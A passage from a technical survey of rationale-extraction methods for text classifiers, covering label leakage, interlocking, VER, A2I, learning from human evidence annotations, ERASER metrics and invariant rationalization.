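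The argument has a gap because two uninformative words can have quite different vectors. A code that uses "the" for one class and "and" for the other may not need a steep function.

Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (2025), measured the predictor's smoothness during training. For each training text, they computed the gradient of the predictor's output with respect to each word in the rationale, then took the size of the average gradient. They used the largest value in the training set as an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. In the 2016 model, this estimate kept rising for much of training.

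They explain the problem by splitting the predictor's loss into two parts. With $Z$ for the rationale and $\hat Y$ for the predicted label,

$$H_c(Y, \hat Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid Z)\,\|\,P(\hat Y \mid Z)\big).$$

The left side is the cross-entropy, the loss that training minimises. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that the rationale leaves about the label. The second measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the correct ones for that rationale. Interlocking can occur because the selector gets feedback only on the sum, so a less informative phrase that the predictor has learned to use well can have a lower loss than a more informative one that it has rarely received.

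Their measurements fit this account. On beer appearance, the selector settled quickly, and after about 100 epochs only around 4% of its selection, or about two tokens in the longest reviews, changed from one training step to the next. On some hotel datasets, the trained predictor was less accurate on the human-marked evidence than on the selector's choices, presumably because it had adapted to those choices.

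Training the predictor on random selections, so that it learns to handle all of them equally well, "does not work at all", according to Liu and colleagues, who tried it on the appearance aspect of beer reviews. They trained a predictor for 300 epochs on a random 12.5% of each review's tokens, drawn afresh at every step, then froze it and trained a selector against it. They attribute the failure to the low share of useful words in a random sample. The result is discouraging for adapting REAL-X to text, though they tried only one dataset and one share of tokens. A mixture of short and long random selections might give the predictor more to learn from.

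Their compromise, VER, explores only rationales close to the current one. During training, it drops each kept token with probability $p$ and replaces the dropped tokens with an equal number chosen at random from the rest of the text. With $p = 0.3$, a 20-token rationale loses about six tokens and gains six others. The predictor therefore learns to predict from nearby selections too, which makes it easier for the selector to move to a better one. The predictor also becomes smoother. With $p = 0.5$, its estimated Lipschitz constant grew very little after about 70 epochs.

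VER is probably better at preventing interlocking than at preventing codes. Random swaps would disrupt a code that depends on a single token, but a selector could signal one class by keeping ten commas, and about seven of them would survive the swaps.

### Training against an attacker

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues use a positive review of a beer's appearance to illustrate their claim about correlations that the selector creates. People marked the description "murky, semi-opaque honey. low head" as the evidence. The 2016 model selected only a full stop, and its predictor still gave the right label. The researchers call the example cherry-picked, so it shows that this failure happens but not how often.

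Negative reviews contain full stops too, and the proposed repair, A2I (Attack to Inspection and Instruction), exploits this. It adds a third network, the *attacker*, which also selects tokens from the review but tries to make the predictor give the wrong label. For two classes, with $f_a$ for the attacker and $f_p$ for the predictor, the attacker minimises

$$H_c\big(1 - Y,\; f_p(f_a(X))\big).$$

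If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker only has to select the full stop from a negative review. Real praise is harder to use this way, because many negative reviews contain none.

The predictor trains on the selector's rationales as usual, but has to give even odds for the attacker's selections. With $f_g$ for the selector, the two networks minimise

$$H_c\big(Y, f_p(f_g(X))\big) + H_c\big([0.5, 0.5],\, f_p(f_a(X))\big),$$

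where the second term trains only the predictor. The attacker trains in alternation with the other two. It has a penalty on length but none on scattered selections, since trivial tokens are often scattered.

Reviews often contain both praise and complaints, so the attacker may also select real evidence. Liu and colleagues show that the predictor can still learn from such evidence. Let $P_1$ be the share of positive reviews that contain a phrase and $P_2$ the share of negative reviews that contain it. If the selector always picks the phrase from the positive reviews and the attacker always picks it from the negative ones, the predictor settles on a probability of "positive" equal to

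$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)}.$$

This is at least 0.75 whenever the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews.

The same formula shows a weakness in the defence. A full stop is equally common in both classes, so the predictor would learn to give it a positive probability of exactly 0.75. That still classifies every positive review correctly, with a loss of 0.29. A phrase that is five times as common in positive reviews would get 0.92, with a loss of 0.09. So A2I doesn't eliminate the code, but it gives the selector a lower loss for choosing real evidence.

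In practice, A2I seems to do better than this calculation suggests. The attacker often reversed the 2016 model's predictions on all three beer aspects. With A2I, its success rate was about 50%, no better than guessing. It would have succeeded every time against a predictor that had settled on 0.75 for full stops.

The high success rate against the 2016 model is weaker evidence that its predictor relied on trivial tokens, because the attacker could also have reversed a positive appearance label by selecting a genuine complaint about the taste or by exploiting the predictor's ordinary mistakes. Liu and colleagues expect training on such complaints to be useful because the predictor learns to ignore opinions about other aspects.

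### Correlation or memorization?

In the experiment that motivates A2I, a predictor given a random tenth of each beer review reached about 95% training accuracy but did badly on validation data. Liu and colleagues take the training accuracy as evidence that the selection had made trivial patterns look informative. But their selector never trained on the labels, so memorization is the more likely explanation.

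Memorization would be feasible. The training set has about 30,000 reviews averaging 144 words, so a tenth of a review is about 14 words. That is usually enough to identify the review, so a predictor could memorize which label goes with it.

Drawing new tokens at every training step would be a good test, because individual fragments would be much harder to memorize. The failed experiment in the VER paper did this, and the predictor couldn't learn the task. That result supports the memorization explanation, though the experiment used appearance reviews and a slightly different share of tokens. Liu and colleagues don't state whether their selector's choices stayed fixed across epochs.

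### A2I against a language model

Liu and colleagues also compared A2I with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model from 2024. They gave one version of Llama two reviews with marked rationales as examples, and fine-tuned the other on the labels alone. The table shows F1 against the human-marked evidence. A2I here uses small recurrent networks and keeps about 10% of the text.

| Dataset | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | 2016 model with A2I |
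|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.8 |
| Beer aroma | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.6 |
| Beer palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.0 |
| Hotel location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 51.7 |
| Hotel service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 36.4 |

The results are mixed, and the comparison is loose because the researchers didn't control the length of Llama's rationales and had GPT-3.5 extract the quoted words when Llama answered in the wrong format. In one failed example, Llama quoted praise for the beer's taste and aftertaste when the task was about appearance. Errors like this may explain part of its low scores with two examples. In the expected format, Llama also reads the full review and writes the label before the rationale, so a good score wouldn't show that the quoted words produced the label.

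### One network that explains its own predictions

Brinner and Zarrieß combine the selector, the predictor and the complement predictor of the three-player game in one transformer. It reads the full text and, in a single pass, outputs a probability and a mask $m^c$ for each class $c$. The mask entries lie between 0 and 1. To train the masks, the method builds two altered texts,

$$x^c = m^c x + (1 - m^c)\, b, \qquad \bar{x}^c = (1 - m^c)\, x + m^c b,$$

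where $b$ is an uninformative vector such as padding. The first text keeps the rationale and fades out the rest, and the second does the reverse. Both go back through the same network. The loss rewards a mask if the network recognises the correct class in the first text, and penalises it if the probability of that class in the second exceeds a small threshold.

This second pass only evaluates the mask. Training doesn't adjust the network to classify the altered texts better, so the classifier never learns to interpret the selector's choices. This removes the feedback that causes both codes and interlocking. No step is random, so ordinary backpropagation is enough.

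This method loses the original guarantee of faithfulness, because the label comes from the full text and any word in it may have contributed. That makes it much closer to predict-select-verify than to a select-then-predict model. The masks could also exploit quirks in how the classifier responds to faded words. Brinner and Zarrieß expect fewer such artefacts than when a method optimises a mask for one text at a time, because quirks tend to differ between texts.

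In a revised version of the paper, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) report results on film reviews and on 954 scientific abstracts about invasive species. For each text, they selected as many tokens as people had marked and measured the overlap between the two sets. On the film reviews, their method had an F1 of 0.544, compared with 0.508 for the two-player design of 2016 and 0.465 for the three-player game. On the abstracts, their method scored 0.416, the two-player design 0.270, the three-player game 0.286 and random selection 0.222.

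Part of this advantage comes from the method's design. Each word's score also affects its neighbours' mask values, and training encourages this influence to spread because people tend to mark long passages. Each abstract can also belong to several classes, which favours a method with a separate mask for each class.

Since the classifier trains on full texts, its accuracy shouldn't suffer much. On the abstracts, the method's classification F1 was lower than an ordinary classifier's in the 2024 version of the paper (0.710 against 0.748) but about the same in the 2025 version (0.777 against 0.776). Brinner and Zarrieß note that results on this dataset vary a good deal between training runs.

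### How much do the repairs help?

The fairest comparison is in the VER paper, which ran several methods on the same six datasets with five random seeds each. The FR results come from the A2I paper, which used one seed and shorter rationales. The table shows F1 against human-marked evidence, with standard deviations in brackets where available.

| Method | Share kept | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Beer palate | Hotel location | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
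|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | about 15% | 66.5 (2.1) | 65.8 (10.4) | 51.2 (4.0) | 52.6 (1.9) | 46.8 (1.4) | 35.6 (0.8) |
| DMR | about 15% | 66.7 (1.2) | 67.2 (4.5) | 52.0 (4.6) | 52.9 (3.5) | 46.9 (2.6) | 35.9 (1.3) |
| A2I | about 15% | 67.1 (1.3) | 67.6 (2.5) | 55.8 (4.1) | 53.1 (2.2) | 47.1 (1.5) | 36.5 (0.7) |
| VER | about 15% | 72.0 (1.5) | 70.0 (3.1) | 59.9 (4.7) | 56.1 (0.4) | 48.0 (0.6) | 38.3 (0.7) |
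| 2016 model | about 10% | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| A2I | about 10% | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 36.4 |
| FR | about 10% | 50.8 | 64.2 | 60.2 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |
| FR with A2I | about 10% | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 47.7 | 39.4 |

The two halves of the table aren't comparable. People marked 18.5% of the words in the appearance reviews, so even a perfect selection of 10% of the words would have an F1 of only about 70.

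With one seed, A2I improved hotel service by 13.6 points and beer appearance by 9.0. With five seeds and longer rationales, it improved them by 0.3 and 0.6 points. Its largest gain in that setting was 4.6 points on palate, roughly equal to the standard deviation. DMR gained even less, though it was added to the 2016 model and used settings tuned for that model. On this evidence, VER is the only one of the three with a clear advantage on most datasets, and that result comes from VER's own paper. On two other tasks, MultiRC and FEVER, VER beat an earlier noise-injection method by less than one point.

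Overlap with human-marked words measures plausibility, not label leakage, so a model can score well even if part of its rationale encodes the label. On beer appearance, VER keeps about 18 tokens of an average review, and about three of them lie outside the marked evidence, which is enough to encode a positive-or-negative label.

Another weakness of the beer data as a test for degenerate rationales is that nearly all the reviews with marked evidence are positive (923 of 936 for appearance, 848 of 877 for aroma and 785 of 805 for palate). A selector could keep sensible phrases in positive reviews and only a hyphen in negative ones, and its overlap score would hardly change. The hyphen in the FR paper's example came from a negative review.

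## What do human evidence annotations add?

FR, A2I and similar methods learn from class labels alone, so the selector must learn what counts as evidence without labeled examples of it. FRESH and the teacher-student method of Dai and Goebel give the selector labels for which words to keep, but those labels come from other models. People can also supply these labels by marking the evidence in the training texts.

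### Where the marks come from

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had annotators highlight the phrases in film reviews that justify a positive or negative verdict. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews, highlighting an average of 8.55 phrases in each. The film reviews in ERASER come from this work.

Zaidan and colleagues used phrases that annotators had marked as evidence to make a classifier more accurate, not to explain its predictions. For every marked phrase, they made a copy of the review without it, and they trained an SVM to be more confident about the original than about the copy. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and it reached 91.7% when only half of those reviews had marks. Marking roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators they timed.

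### Training a selector on the marks

Let $r_i$ be 1 if a person marked word $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be the selector's probability of keeping that word. The usual loss for a text of $n$ words is the cross-entropy between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{marks}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r_i \log p_i + (1-r_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

If the annotators marked whole sentences, the sum runs over sentences. In a *pipeline*, the selector trains on this loss alone, and the predictor trains separately. In joint training, the loss joins the prediction loss:

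$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{marks}}.$$

*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) uses this version without the 2016 model's length penalty, because the marks already determine how much text to keep, but DeYoung and colleagues keep the 2016 penalties.

### The ERASER benchmark

ERASER made such comparisons easier by putting seven datasets with marked evidence into one format. The last column of the table gives the kappa for annotators' agreement on which words to mark.

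| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Infer a treatment's effect from a clinical trial article | 4,761 | – |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movies | Classify a film review as positive or negative | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Decide whether a passage supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.85 |
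| MultiRC | Decide whether a proposed answer is true | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question that needs common sense | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 0.74 |

The agreement figures for BoolQ, Movies and e-SNLI are somewhat inflated because DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents.

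ERASER scores the overlap between a model's rationale and the human annotations in two ways. The first compares individual tokens. If a person marked a phrase of ten tokens and the selector keeps eight tokens, seven of them inside the phrase, the token precision is 7/8 and the recall is 7/10, which gives a token F1 of 0.78. The second divides the overlap by the union of the two spans, which is 7/11 or 0.64 in this example. The selected span counts as a match if the result exceeds 0.5, and an F1 score over these matches gives partial credit for phrases with slightly different boundaries.

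ERASER's two faithfulness scores are the drops in probability described earlier. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$, $R$ for the rationale, and $x \setminus R$ for the text without it. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus R)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(R)_j.$$

If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.35 without the rationale and 0.84 on the rationale alone, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.06, both good results. For methods that only rank words by importance, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

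The results on film reviews show why ERASER needs both overlap and faithfulness scores. DeYoung and colleagues explained one BERT-based classifier with attention and with LIME. Attention's ranking of the words agreed better with the human annotations (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but LIME's ranking scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness (0.187 against 0.129). ERASER gives no faithfulness score to models that make a hard selection, so it scores a supervised selector only on its overlap with the human annotations and on its predictions.

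### Three more designs

DeYoung and colleagues trained the 2016 model with and without the marks. Three other groups made the same comparison with designs of their own.

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, use one network for both selection and prediction. They split a document into sentences and run BERT on each sentence separately, together with the claim or question. BERT produces a score for each label, and the highest of these is the sentence's confidence $c_i$. Training minimises a weighted sum of the sentences' prediction losses $\ell_i$:

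$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}}.$$

If one sentence has a loss of 0.1 and another a loss of 1.5, weighting them equally gives a total loss of 0.8, while confidence weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.24. Training reduces this total, so it raises the confidence assigned to sentences that lead to the right label. At test time, the sentence with the highest confidence is the rationale, and its label is the prediction. The supervised version adds a loss that raises the confidence assigned to sentences the annotators marked and lowers it for the others.

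This design also limits label leakage. The network never processes two sentences together, so it can't infer the label from one and signal it by selecting another. The choice of sentence can reveal only that the others scored lower.

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, keep a separate selector and predictor, and select whole sentences. Their objective comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while preserving what matters for a task. The rationale should carry a lot of information about the label and little about the rest of the text. In practice they minimise

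$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-\log q(y \mid z \odot x)\big] + \beta \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(\pi)\big),$$

where $q$ is the predictor's probability, $z_j$ is the mask entry for sentence $j$, and $\pi$ is the share of sentences that the rationale should contain. With $\pi = 0.2$, keeping a sentence with 99% probability costs 1.54 and dropping it with 99% probability costs 0.18. A plain length penalty charges nothing for dropping a sentence, so it can push the selector too far. On BoolQ, with a target of 20%, a penalty that applied only above the target led to rationales with 4% of the sentences, while the new objective led to 22%. The cost is the same for every sentence, however, so the term doesn't favour real evidence over a code.

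When marks are available for part of the training data, Paranjape and colleagues replace the second term with a loss on the marks:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-\log q(y \mid z \odot x)\big] - \gamma \sum_j r_j \log p(z_j = 1 \mid x).$$

As written, this penalises the selector for missing marked sentences but not for keeping unmarked ones. The selector can't keep everything at test time because the share of sentences it keeps is fixed.

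Carton and colleagues used a BERT version of the 2016 design, trained with the Gumbel-softmax. The model always keeps the claim in FEVER and the question in MultiRC, and selects only from the passage.

### What the marks changed

The table shows each model trained without and with the marks. Paranjape and colleagues used marks for a quarter of the training examples, and the other studies used marks for all of them. Prediction scores are accuracy or F1, depending on the study. Overlap is token F1, except for Glockner and colleagues, who counted sentences. Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable.

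| Study | Dataset | Prediction: full text | Prediction: without marks | Prediction: with marks | Overlap: without marks | Overlap: with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | FEVER | – | 71.8 | 71.9 | 0.0 | 23.4 |
| | MultiRC | – | 64.8 | 65.5 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| | Movies | – | 92.0 | 91.4 | 32.2 | 28.5 |
| | CoS-E | – | 47.6 | 47.7 | 0.0 | 33.1 |
| | e-SNLI | – | 90.3 | 91.7 | 37.9 | 69.2 |
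| Glockner and colleagues | FEVER | 90.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 79.7 | 91.9 |
| | MultiRC | 67.7 | 66.8 | 69.1 | 21.4 | 46.1 |
| | Movies | 90.1 | 60.6 | 85.8 | 40.4 | 72.6 |
| Paranjape and colleagues | FEVER | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 42.7 | 63.9 |
| | MultiRC | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 24.9 | 54.0 |
| | Movies | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| | BoolQ | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 12.8 | 19.2 |
| | Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 6.9 | 10.8 |
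| Carton and colleagues | FEVER | 90.2 | 88.3 | 90.7 | 22.6 | 68.4 |
| | MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 22.2 | 46.5 |
| | e-SNLI | 89.7 | 88.9 | 87.8 | 40.6 | 58.7 |

Overlap with the human marks rose in 15 of the 16 comparisons, as expected, because the models were trained to reproduce those marks. The zeros in the table's first rows exaggerate the gain, since DeYoung and colleagues report that at least two of those unsupervised selectors had collapsed in training. The table omits their results on BoolQ and Evidence Inference, where overlap was zero with or without training on the marks.

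The effect on predictions was much smaller, usually under three points, and four scores fell. The one large gain, for Glockner and colleagues' model on film reviews, came from correcting a problem with the model's design. Negative reviews often contain sentences of pure praise, and a model that judges each sentence separately is trained to label those negative too. Human annotations identify the sentences that reflect the overall verdict.

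A pipeline can predict much better than a jointly trained model. In DeYoung and colleagues' tests on Evidence Inference, a pipeline of two BERT models reached a prediction score of 70.8, against 46.1 for the joint model. On film reviews the pipeline scored lower, 86.0 against 91.4, possibly because it could select only whole sentences. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of joint training, because DeYoung and colleagues couldn't run the joint model with BERT on the larger datasets.

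### When do marks help accuracy?

Carton and colleagues first tested whether the text marked by human annotators is itself useful to a classifier. A BERT model trained on full MultiRC passages got 68% of the answers right when given full passages and 74% when given only the marked sentences. A selector that picked exactly those sentences could therefore, in principle, raise accuracy by six points without any change to the predictor.

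Real selectors make mistakes, so Carton and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the human rationales. The advantage over the full text disappeared once they removed about 40% of the marked tokens. Adding an equal number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm. On FEVER and e-SNLI, a selector would have to find more than 90% of the marked tokens to beat the full text.

This suggests that a selector should include too much text rather than too little. Carton and colleagues tried several ways to encourage that. They gave annotated tokens more weight in the loss, selected whole sentences, and replaced the mask with tags on the words the selector chose. They also tried training only on annotations that let the predictor find the right label, but this didn't help, perhaps because it left less training data.

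Their best models reached an accuracy of 71.2% on MultiRC (compared with 68.1% for ordinary BERT), 91.5% on FEVER (90.2%) and 90.1% on e-SNLI (89.7%), though the e-SNLI difference wasn't statistically significant. All three models used the tags, so their predictors received the complete text and the faithfulness guarantee no longer held. With ordinary masking, models trained with the marks roughly matched BERT on FEVER and did worse on the other two datasets.

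Some recent models make the same trade-off. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses human annotations to guide a classifier's attention, and presents the words with the most attention as the explanation. *Less Is Moral* (2026), which detects moral values in text, trains a selector on human annotations and blends the selector's output with the attention weights. Neither model removes the unselected words.

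Even then, the gains are unreliable. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four small language models to align their attention with human evidence annotations on 14 tasks. Average performance improved on six to eight tasks, depending on the model. The clearest benefit came when BERT had to recognise arguments about topics absent from its training data, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

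Kamp and colleagues also expected annotations with good sufficiency scores to be the most useful for training, but found no such link. Three of the four models classified texts with bad sufficiency scores correctly more often than texts with good ones. The way the score is calculated may partly explain this. If it uses the probability of the correct label, as in their illustration, a high probability on the full text makes the prediction correct and also allows a larger drop when the model sees only the annotated words.

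### Missing marks and disagreement

The loss treats every unmarked word as one the selector should drop, but annotators often leave evidence unmarked. Zaidan and colleagues told theirs, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." In a FEVER example from Glockner and colleagues, the claim is that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence in the passage states this directly, and the next describes how her first three marriages and her last one ended. Either sentence alone supports the claim, but if an annotator marks only one, the loss and the overlap score both penalise a selector for choosing the other.

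DeYoung and colleagues collected complete marks for some of the test data, which makes the scores fairer but doesn't correct the training data.

Annotators also differ in how much they mark. In the film-review study, one person marked an average of 5.0 phrases per review and another marked 11.4. The second annotator at least partly marked 80% of the first's phrases, while the first at least partly marked 40% of the second's. So they mostly agreed on the obvious evidence but differed on how much else to mark. Annotators sometimes disagreed about what a phrase showed. One marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence that a review was positive, and another marked part of it as evidence that the same review was negative.

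In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) treat an annotator's choice of phrases as a random process, so the marks are evidence about what matters, not a complete list. Most later work merges several annotators' marks into a single mask. On posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, Kamp and colleagues mostly got better results by keeping every word that any annotator had marked than by keeping only the words that all of them had marked. This fits the finding that missing evidence hurts more than extra words.

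### Do marks make a rationale more faithful?

Marks do make the simplest codes expensive. Take a review of 100 tokens in which a person marked a phrase of six, and suppose that the selector gives each token a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. Suppose also that the phrase alone lets the predictor give the right label a probability of 90%, while a comma that works as a code lets it be certain. With $\lambda = 1$, the losses are:

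| What the selector keeps | Prediction loss | Loss on the marks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marked phrase | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Only the comma | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The phrase and the comma | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The comma can no longer replace the evidence, but adding it to the evidence gives the lowest loss. The resulting explanation would look almost perfect to a user and would score well on overlap. A code can add even less loss if it uses words on which annotators are evenly split. The best probability for such a word is 0.5, and a selector that outputs 0.55 for one class and 0.45 for the other adds only 0.005 to that word's loss. If the model keeps every word with a probability above 0.5, it keeps this word for only one class, which is enough to signal the label.

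A pipeline removes the incentive for such codes because the prediction loss never reaches the selector. But the human marks can also encode the label, since annotators knew it when they chose the words. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark words in both sentences for a contradiction, but could mark words only in the second sentence for a neutral pair. The location of the marks therefore partly reveals the label.

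Carton and colleagues found that BERT trained on full e-SNLI texts got 73.9% right from the marked words alone. After it had also trained on marked words, it got nearly 100% right from them, compared with the 89.7% it achieved with the full text. They think label leakage is the probable cause. A selector that learned to reproduce these marks perfectly would have to classify the pair first and then choose words to suit the answer.

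This may also explain an odd result in ERASER. On e-SNLI, the pipeline's rationales matched the human marks about as well as the supervised joint model's did (70.1 against 69.2), but the pipeline scored only 73.3 on prediction, against the joint model's 91.7. The pipeline's predictor was trained on human marks and could have learned to rely on a pattern that the selector reproduced imperfectly.

Film review annotations have a less obvious version of the problem. Annotators marked reasons to see a film if the review was positive and reasons to avoid it if the review was negative, so the marks in a mixed review show only the evidence for its overall verdict. A selector trained on them learns to predict the verdict and select the evidence that supports it, much like the disguised selector that Zheng and colleagues constructed.

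Imitating people can also hide the real basis of a decision, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the dominant selector. Glockner and colleagues found something similar in a model trained on MultiRC. Their unsupervised model selected a marked sentence in only 36% of the cases where it correctly called an answer false. Supervision raised this to 80%, by far the largest improvement for any combination of true and predicted labels. Yet the marked sentence was hardly necessary for these decisions. An ordinary BERT model still recognised 82% of the false answers after the researchers deleted all the marked evidence from the passages, apparently because it treats a lack of support as a sign that the answer is false. The supervised model displays the sentence a person would cite, but many other sentences would probably have led it to the same label.

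## Can rationales avoid spurious correlations in the data?

A selector trained only on ratings can pick praise for a beer's taste as evidence for its smell rating, because praise for one aspect helps predict the ratings for others. Lei and colleagues found that the ratings for two aspects of a beer had an average correlation of 63.5%, with the highest, 79.1%, between taste and the overall score. Annotators can teach the selector that praise for taste is not evidence for the smell rating by marking only the sentences about smell.

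The high precision that Lei and colleagues reported in 2016 comes from reviews they filtered to weaken these correlations. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicted its rating from the other four ratings. They selected the reviews with the largest prediction errors, where the drinker had rated this aspect differently from the rest, and stopped adding reviews when the correlation among those selected began to rise sharply. Taste still had a correlation of more than 50% with the overall rating, so they left it out of the rationale experiments. This filtering requires ratings for the other aspects, which most datasets don't have.

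### Why mutual information rewards the wrong sentence

Joint training looks for the rationale from which the predictor can best predict the label. Most papers describe this as maximising the mutual information between rationale and label, or MMI for short:

$$\max_R\; I(Y; R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R).$$

The selector can't change $H(Y)$, the uncertainty about the label before reading anything, so it minimises the uncertainty that remains after reading the rationale. The formula doesn't depend on why a rationale predicts the label.

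*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with three sentences from a beer review, each either positive or negative. The sentence about smell influences the smell rating, and the two agree 90% of the time. The rating influences the final sentence, which gives the overall verdict, and these also agree 90% of the time. The sentence about palate copies the other two sentences if they agree and is random if they don't. All three sentences therefore predict the smell rating with the same 90% accuracy, so MMI does not favor the one about smell.

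Allowing a longer rationale makes the problem worse. In this example, the smell sentence alone leaves 0.33 nats of uncertainty about the rating, but the smell sentence and the overall verdict together leave only 0.18. If the length limit allows two sentences, adding the verdict therefore scores better under MMI.

Spurious correlations also occur outside text. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that in RAVDESS, a set of recordings of acted emotions, superficial visual features had about as much mutual information with the emotion label as features of the actors' expressions did.

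Spurious correlations in the data exist before a selector chooses any words, unlike the correlations that selectors create in degenerate rationales. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* calls the first kind *feature correlation* and the second *mask correlation*.

### Invariant Rationalization

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes an image classifier that learned to associate cows with green pastures and failed to recognise cows on sandy beaches. Photographs from several sources, which researchers call *environments*, could have revealed the problem, because cows have the same shape everywhere but are not always on grass.

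Chang and colleagues apply this idea to rationales. For beer reviews, they suggest the brand as a possible environment, since some brands are better at appearance and others at palate. Their method still maximises mutual information, but under the condition that the label is independent of the environment $E$ once the rationale is known:

$$\max_R\; I(Y; R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Y \perp E \mid R.$$

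In the three-sentence example, suppose smell sentences are positive 50% of the time in one environment and 60% in another. When the smell sentence is positive, the chance of a positive rating is 90% in both environments. When the overall verdict is positive, the chance is 90% in the first environment but 92.6% in the second, so the verdict fails the condition. The palate sentence also fails, because the chance is 90% in the first environment and 91.2% in the second when that sentence is positive.

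To enforce the condition, Chang and colleagues train two predictors on the same rationales. One receives only the rationale and has the loss $L_i$. The other also receives the environment and has the loss $L_e$. The selector minimises

$$L_i + \lambda \max(L_i - L_e,\, 0),$$

plus terms for length and continuity. If knowing the environment helps the second predictor, the rationale must contain something whose meaning changes between environments, and the selector pays a penalty for it. With sufficiently powerful predictors, the gap equals $H(Y \mid R) - H(Y \mid R, E)$, which is zero exactly when the condition holds. Only the training data need environment labels, since the first predictor works without them.

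Chang and colleagues also prove that, in their three-sentence model, selecting only the smell sentence minimizes loss in the worst possible new environment.

The method, called INVRAT, was tested on IMDB film reviews with a comma or a full stop added at the start of each sentence. The choice of mark matched the review's label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% or 30% of the time in the test data, so a model that relied on the punctuation would usually be misled. The 2016 model selected the added marks in 78.24% of the test reviews and got 72.25% of the labels right. INVRAT never selected them and got 87.05% right.

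Chang and colleagues left the three-player game out of this test because it would obviously fail. Its complement predictor could predict the label from any planted mark that the selector dropped, so training favors a selector that keeps every mark. The comprehensiveness requirement, which Yu and colleagues introduced to prevent degenerate rationales, therefore makes it harder for the selector to ignore misleading marks.

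For a more natural test, they trained on unfiltered beer reviews. They used the same kind of regression as Lei and colleagues, but to find reviews with *strong* correlations. They took 5,000 reviews for one environment from the quarter with the smallest prediction errors, and 5,000 for the other from the next quarter. The table shows results for 20-word rationales. Accuracy is on validation reviews with weaker correlations, and F1 measures overlap with human annotations.

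| Method | Appearance: accuracy | Appearance: F1 | Aroma: accuracy | Aroma: F1 | Palate: accuracy | Palate: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | 77.7% | 12.3 | 78.9% | 34.3 | 77.1% | 21.6 |
| Three-player game | 82.6% | 14.5 | 83.0% | 35.8 | 79.8% | 22.6 |
| INVRAT | 81.3% | 53.5 | 81.9% | 42.6 | 80.5% | 48.0 |

For the appearance aspect, only 13.5% of the words that the 2016 model selected were in the annotated passages, compared with about 18% for random words in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The model's accuracy was only a few points below INVRAT's, so accuracy would hardly have revealed that it was mostly using other aspects. In a separate test, crowd workers saw only a rationale and guessed which aspect it was about. They guessed most accurately with INVRAT's rationales at every length.

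### Missing or uninformative environments

If the environments are identical, giving the second predictor a review's environment label does not improve its predictions. The gap is then zero for every rationale, and the method reduces to MMI.

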